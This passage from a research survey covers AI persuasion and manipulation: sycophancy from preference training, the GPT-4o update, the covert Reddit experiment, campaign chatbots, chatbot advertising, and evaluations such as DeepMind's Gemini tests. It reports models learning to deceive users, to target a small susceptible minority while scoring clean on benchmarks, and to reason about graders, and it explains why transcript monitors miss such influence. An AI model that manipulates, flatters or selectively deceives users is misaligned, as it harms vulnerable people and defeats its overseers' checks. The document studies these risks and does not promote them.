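Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward instead of keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the model at first agrees with the false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and d is 1. Training raises agreement to 40% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 2. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, d would be −1, and training at β = 1 would cut agreement to 8%. A model that never agreed with the false belief before training would not start to, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them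 at zero. The training therefore amplifies a preference already in the ratings, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common in their experiments.

### Learning whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could make a model manipulative. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

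| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking travel | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A conversation in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
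| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nothing in the model's instructions asked for it.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, in one case just 2%. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

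Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only for honest advice, and the other two give one only for harmful encouragement.

| The model's behaviour | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the two | Total | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 | 0% |
| Harmful to everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Harmful only to the two | 98 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The third policy scores best, so training favours it if the model can tell the two groups apart. A check of average behaviour would show good conduct in 98% of conversations, and a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A standard benchmark may not detect any harmful behaviour if its questions contain no sign that the user is susceptible. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it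 scored no worse than the original model.

On these assumptions, harmful encouragement raises the model's expected reward whenever more than half of the people who show a particular sign are susceptible, so the model need not identify susceptible users perfectly. But if only 2% of all users are susceptible, the sign has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. Personality scores inferred from ordinary writing are much too inaccurate for that, but a message in which somebody comes close to asking for permission to drink again could be enough.

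The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a separate model to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

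### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem affected real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment,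 and it did not come from an experiment that removed one change at a time.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which had good results, and a trial with a small group of users, who liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. The user trial was partly circular because it used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, and the new model had been trained to get them.

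GPT-4o flattered users in general, so the public noticed within days. A model that flattered only the 2% of users most likely to be harmed by flattery would not have caused the same outcry.

### Side effects of a warmer tone

Developers can also make a model more sycophantic without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, telling it to make them warmer but keep the meaning and the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers.

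The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

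Warmth itself was probably the cause, because accuracy mostly held steady or improved when Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. One possible explanation is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn the two habits together from human text. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector, which made a model friendlier, also made it more sycophantic.

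Commercial developers may avoid some of this with more elaborate training, such as rewarding accuracy and warmth together. The experiment used a simple method, but many small companies that build companion apps probably use something similar.

### What flattery does to its recipients

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. Readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writers of 2,000 posts were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean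 up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or criticised them. On seven-point scales, those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

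These figures compare support with criticism, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using disputes in which outside readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and their effects were larger.

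In one study, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, humanlike style had no detectable effect on people's judgements, while the content of the reply had a large effect. This fits the earlier evidence that friendly wording alone does little to change minds. Warmth training is riskier than a friendly tone because it can change the content of a model's replies as well as their tone.

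People's preference for sycophantic replies could also keep the problem going. If people rate these replies highly and the developer trains on the ratings, the next model will be more sycophantic unless another reward signal counteracts the effect.

### Does preference training add persuasive power?

Training a model to please people does not necessarily teach it to change their minds. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) separated some of the stages of training. They took a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed and trained it on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. The 835 American participants read either neutral texts or texts on ten political issues written by one of these versions or by GPT-4.

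Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. The final stage, preference optimisation, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, did increase persuasion by using a model built to pick the most persuasive replies.

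The experiment cannot show persuasion arising by accident, because the last two stages both aimed at it. GPT-4's personalised arguments also moved people no more than the neutral texts did, an odd result that calls for caution because GPT-4 has proved persuasive in many other experiments. The researchers did not register their plan in advance.

### Is it manipulation if nobody meant it?

If the assistant had learned from customers' ratings to mislead Hanna, definitions of manipulation that require intent would not clearly apply. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* deals with this by separating four questions: whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether the system intended it, whether the person was unaware of it, and whether it did harm.

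On its definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that it does not require humanlike reasoning either. The aim is to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. A chatbot that happens to frighten one customer into buying a ring has made a mistake, but one that reliably frightens only anxious customers may meet the definition.

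Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an answer, so these passages cannot settle whether the model had intent.

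The model's behaviour is better evidence, because its advice changed when the researchers gave it two copies of the same user with different character traits. That rules out chance, but it does not prove that the model was planning, since it could have learned to associate certain traits with certain replies. The definition's phrase "can be understood as" is loose enough to cover that case, though a stricter definition would exclude it.

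Some newer models reason explicitly about their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks cases in which the model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. This comes closer to planning, although the reasoning is about a grader rather than a customer. When the reward comes from customers' ratings, the customer is also the grader.

For preventing harm, asking what training rewards is more useful than asking what the system intends, because a developer can inspect and change the rewards. A system's lack of intent does not excuse the company behind it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

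### From simulated users to deployed models

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeatedly releasing a harmful chatbot to the public would be expensive and probably unethical. They concede that some of the simulated ratings are unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of people rating this way is enough.

Ratings from real users give some support to the concern that training on user approval could encourage manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more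 often than average. However, users tended to rate these conversations poorly when they seemed to have acted on the advice. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes favoured the riskier reply.

The incentive in the simulations therefore exists among real users too. This does not mean that Claude learned to target anyone, and many of these users had asked it to make their decisions for them. Commercial models also learn from many reward signals, not only user ratings. The GPT-4o update shows that training can still produce general flattery, but the evidence for learned targeting still comes from 2024 simulations with small models.

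Developers have since reported progress on sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 also remarked much more often that it might be in a test, which makes its good results harder to interpret. An improved average would look much the same if a model still flattered the few people who rewarded it most.

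## Is this being done outside the laboratory?

Campaigns, companies, criminals and at least one team of researchers have used AI to influence people who had not signed up for an experiment. The effects are harder to judge because the people who run such systems rarely publish measurements of them. The table separates evidence of use from evidence of effect.

| Case | Evidence of use | Evidence of effect |
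|---|---|---|
| Covert experiment on Reddit | Strong: the researchers described it themselves | Moderate: many users said they had changed their minds, but the comparison with human writers was not randomised |
| Campaign chatbots in US elections | Strong: campaigns and their suppliers describe them | Weak: mostly counts of replies |
| Advertising in and from chatbots | Strong: the companies announced it | Strong in an experiment with books, unknown for commercial systems |
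| Romance scams | Moderate: interviews with people who worked in them | Weak: one small experiment with volunteers |
| GoLaxy, a Chinese data firm | Moderate for profiling, weaker for AI personas: leaked documents, which the firm disputes | None |

### The secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich answered posts there with AI-written comments without disclosing it. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system personalised its replies.

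1. A language model read the last 100 posts and comments by the person who had posted the opinion, and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B used these guesses to write 16 candidate replies.
3. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

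The researchers randomly assigned posts to this method or one of two others. For generic replies, they ran the same tournament but gave the models only the post. For "community aligned" replies, they used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% |
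| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% |

Knowing the writer's attributes added only 1.2 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for that difference runs from about 7 points worse to 9.5 points better, so the experiment cannot show whether the profile helped. The small gain still fits the laboratory finding that tailoring adds little.

The AI's lead over humans is large but harder to interpret. Human replies on a public forum include hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. A fairer comparison is with regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalised replies outperformed about 98% of them. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts were later deleted, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Everyone who posts on this forum has asked other people to argue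 with them, so the results may not apply to people who haven't.

Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). Such comments are manipulative on most definitions, even when their arguments are sound, because they mislead readers about who is speaking and why they should listen. The summary does not report results for these comments separately, so it is unclear whether the false identities helped. According to iAfrica, the researchers also falsely told the models that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

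The Decoder counted 1,783 comments from the accounts, and the researchers report that no user raised a suspicion that an AI had written them. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) adds that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

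Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and that its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that their findings would help platforms defend themselves, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage imitators. The researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders have only the short summary. The university promised a stricter review that would involve online communities beforehand.

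### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Chatbots openly canvassed voters in the 2026 US elections. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Watson, 2026) describes language models that hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used them in his campaign, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening to them.

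A person usually writes and sends the first campaign text to a voter, and an AI takes over if the voter answers, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, one supplier of these chatbots, has them send a single sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. The company worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about 50 by the summer of 2026.

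Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor used a Convos chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the result does not show what the chatbot contributed.

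Another supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But it also reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both rates could be right if campaigns text the same people several times.

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending has risen more than 3,000-fold since the 2024 elections and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total is little evidence of microtargeting or rapport-building conversation, because an AI-generated advertisement may be the same for everybody and viewers cannot reply to it.

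### Advertising in and from chatbots

Companies have begun to use chatbots for advertising. In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use what people told its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and posts they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who had chatted about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not select advertisements using conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea.

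OpenAI puts advertisements next to the conversation. In January 2026 it announced that it would test them in ChatGPT with American adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to label advertisements, keep them apart from the answers and show none near conversations about health or politics. It also said advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

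Whether such promises protect people depends on which features of a sponsored chatbot persuade them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

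| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

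Chance alone would give 20% in the middle column. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did make a difference, and labels did not reliably reduce that effect. OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not influence answers therefore matters more than its promise to label advertisements, though the first promise is harder for outsiders to check.

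The chatbot was about a third less successful when the intent was hidden, but it still did far better than the neutral chatbot. Hanna's travel shop asked its assistant for something similar.

Participants had little at stake, because they were getting a book anyway. When offered a dollar instead, about two-thirds took it, and persuasion did not significantly change that share. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, so most of those who had chosen the book still chose it. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice somebody is already making, but it does not show that a chatbot can create a wish to buy.

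### Scams and state propaganda

Romance scammers build rapport more deliberately than shops do. Gressel and colleagues studied romance scams in which the relationship leads to a fake investment. Criminal syndicates have run these scams with trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations, which is expensive and exposes the syndicates to the police. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and concluded that scammers were already using language models widely. In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to write messages and create fake profiles for romance and investment fraud. Neither source establishes how much more money scammers take by using AI.

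Governments have a similar use for invented friends. In 2025, Vanderbilt University scholars Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson made public 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, which The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* summarises, the firm collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles, and uses generative AI to run fake people who adapt to their targets. The files include dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

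The documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy collected and wanted to sell than of what it did. Goldstein and Benson conclude that it ran operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese research group found plans to watch politicians, track opinion during elections and divide Taiwanese society. For the United States, Firstpost reported that no direct campaigns had yet come to light. According to Defense One (2025), there is no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls the firm.

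A New York Times report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, gives further reasons for caution. The source of the documents was probably an employee angry about pay and conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the DeepSeek models that the firm reportedly used were widely available. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and called the report misinformation. But after the newspaper contacted GoLaxy, the company removed references to its national security work for the Chinese government from its website, so its denial deserves little weight. The documents include no measurement of whether a persona changed anyone's mind.

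An OpenAI report gives separate evidence of profiling. A ChatGPT user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement tried to draft status reports on covert operations, one of which mentioned 300 operators in a single province. The operators used Chinese models running on their own machines to write content and to monitor and profile targets. The operation still needed hundreds of staff, so it was far from an autonomous network of personas.

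### Why reach can matter more than persuasive power

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, but experiments skip that step by paying participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes that step into account. Its two experiments, with 10,417 Americans, compared Claude chatbots with videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were instructed to listen, acknowledge emotions and build rapport, but they were no more persuasive than the videos. In the first experiment, the chatbots and the videos each raised support for letting unauthorised immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points, and a little over half of that shift remained after five weeks.

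The researchers then simulated the cost of each method, including the cost of getting people's attention. Persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study gives the chatbot range as $48 to $75. Although the chatbot cost less, the researchers concluded that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily, because a campaign with enough money can buy more television advertising but can't make more people willing to chat.

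The Wisconsin figures show how tight that limit is. The number of voters a text campaign persuades is roughly

people contacted × share who reply × share of those persuaded.

Texting 1.1 million people, with a reply rate of 0.9% and the 13-point effect from the experiment, would have persuaded about 1,300 voters. To persuade 10,000, the group would have had to text about 8.5 million people, and Wisconsin has only about 6 million. With a chatbot twice as persuasive, it would still have had to text more than 4 million. Raising the reply rate to 5% instead would lower the number to about 1.5 million. These estimates are rough because people who answer political texts may be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants, and some people may change their minds after reading the first text without replying.

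Chatbots that people already use don't have to win attention in this way. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites research, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm, estimating that people ask chatbots 650,000 questions about politics every week. These chatbots are limited instead by what users want to talk about. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant, for instance, seldom found an opening to mention basic income. A shopping assistant rarely has this problem, since its users come to talk about what to buy.

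Scammers can also profit even if thousands of people ignore their first message, because they can take the life savings of someone who replies. A campaign that persuades only one person in a thousand, by contrast, has wasted most of its money.

### The dispute over missing effects

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuaded people outside experiments as well as it does inside them, the results should be visible by now. Republican groups placed most of the AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If those advertisements had caused a late swing, the polls would have underestimated the Republicans instead. One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted. Foreign operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations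 scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments, where participants volunteer their attention, read long messages, treat the AI as trustworthy by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon also regards attention as the limiting factor. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots."

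Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch objects, for example, that the study in which AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did involved only fractions of a pound. Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and capturing attention.

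The election evidence is weaker than it looks. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and the advertisements were not conversations. Democrats such as Parsi also used chatbots, so some effects may have cancelled out. When polls miss by four points, a one-point effect in either direction would be undetectable. The midterms count against a large, general effect of AI on votes, but they do not rule out a small effect, or a large effect on a few people.

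Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because researchers must respect ethical limits that a propagandist or scammer would ignore. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch points out that when OpenAI had raters judge GPT-4o's arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The Zurich accounts, which lied about who they were, reached the 98th on the forum itself. The two tests differed in too many ways to show that lying caused the gap. Linch also argues that today's human-level ability offers little reassurance, because AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders.

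Successful influence can also stay hidden. People who sell campaign chatbots told NPR that their clients don't like to go public, partly to protect what works. Users of r/ChangeMyView talked to AI accounts for four months without noticing that they were AI, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when an unlabelled chatbot tried to persuade them. A lack of public reports therefore doesn't prove that these methods fail, but it isn't evidence that they work either, and anyone could use the same argument to defend a belief in an influence that doesn't exist.

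A better test would measure only the people who talk to the chatbot. If the Wisconsin chatbot did win over 1,300 of 1.1 million voters, that is 0.12% of them, and a survey comparing people who received texts with people who did not would need nearly three million people in each group to detect the effect reliably. A campaign could instead have the chatbot discuss the candidate with half of the people who reply and something neutral, such as where to vote, with the other half. An effect of 13 points among them could be detected with about 230 people in each group, and Vector Political alone has had at least 20,000 conversations.

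## How is it tested for, and what weakens it?

In the most thorough test so far, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, had it talk to thousands of people, and compared their later choices with those of people who had only read about the subject. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and instructing the model to be accurate have both worked as safeguards in experiments. Labeling text as AI-written has made almost no difference. None of these measures stops a model from choosing true statements that exploit a person's vulnerabilities.

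### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The policy studies asked about proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a tablet that puts users to sleep within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of them groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

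Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Hidden goal plus cues.** Gemini had secret instructions to win the person over to one side, using manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt and fear.
- **Hidden goal only.** Gemini had a secret goal but no instruction to use the cues, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent information.
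- **Information cards.** People turned over cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.

Because the cards were one-sided too, the results show what a conversation with Gemini added to a biased leaflet, not its whole effect.

The researchers measured efficacy (how often people moved the way they were pushed) and propensity (how often the model used manipulative cues). People who began on the opposite side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale, and those who began on the same side counted if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition, or by giving up bonus money for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities and products, but didn't tell participants until afterwards.

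The table gives percentages worked out from the paper's counts. The first three rows include only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal plus cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
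| Gave up bonus money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report that in policy, the odds of changing sides were 2.1 times as high with the cues as with the cards. The odds were 3.4 times as high in finance and 1.4 times as high in health. The differences in bonus money could be due to chance in policy and health, but not in finance.

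Gemini did worst in health, where the version with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The health cards were also harder to beat because they were presented as reviews by other users. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer who tested a model only on politics in Britain would therefore learn little about how it might affect investors in India.

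### Why counting manipulative cues is not enough

To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model check Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight cues, including guilt, fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet 49% of people changed sides in the first case and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

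People were less likely to shift in the direction Gemini was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show what effect these cues have, because a model may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting. The comparison between randomly assigned conditions avoids that problem, and it also suggests that the extra cues had little effect. Sabour and colleagues found something similar when they gave a list of manipulation tactics to an agent with a hidden aim.

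The most likely explanation is that a model with a goal can already persuade people by presenting facts that favour one side, which none of the eight cues covers. Cues may matter more outside policy, since telling the model to use them in health raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But the researchers counted cues only in policy, where they had checked the second model's judgements, so nobody knows whether the cues or something else in the prompt caused the increase.

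A test based only on transcripts can therefore detect objectionable conduct, or process harm, but it can't measure how much a model influences people. The conduct is still worth detecting, because shaming a customer is wrong even if she buys nothing. But a developer that trained a model to avoid the eight cues could report a large improvement even if the model changed as many minds as before.

The counts of cues are themselves uncertain. The second model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set full of borderline cases. When experts reviewed a few of those cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below chance. Simulated users make such tests much cheaper but also distort the results. When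 a language model played the participant, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of replies when told to use them and in 22.3% when given only the goal, over twice the rates with real people.

Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation, companionship and romance to future work, so little can be inferred from their evaluation about a model that knows its user's anxieties or has talked to the same person for a year. The effects they measured may also be larger than those in daily life, where people aren't paid to discuss a topic. Velez and colleagues draw that lesson from their own study, in which a covert assistant barely changed opinions in eight weeks. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

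### How developers treat the risk

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and told Axios that it had developed new tests, including some with human participants.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the category. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such a model, because it expects that the harm would come slowly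 and society could defend itself. The definition contains no number, so it doesn't settle which evaluation results would meet it. A shopping assistant that pressed anxious customers into buying things they didn't need would fall far below the threshold.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion. OpenAI says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that including persuasion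 had been one of the best things about the first version and that other laboratories' frameworks lacked it too.

Anthropic's framework was among those. The company published measurements of its models' persuasiveness in April 2024, but said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive AI was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

These choices matter because a ban on campaigning restricts what customers may do, while a capability threshold commits the developer to measuring its own model. OpenAI can enforce its ban only when it notices a breach, and breaches are hard to notice because a private conversation that breaks the rule looks much like one that doesn't.

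### Labels and warnings

Labelling messages as AI-written is the simplest safeguard, and lawmakers favour it. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that by 0.1 points (95% range: 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more), even though nearly everybody believed the label.

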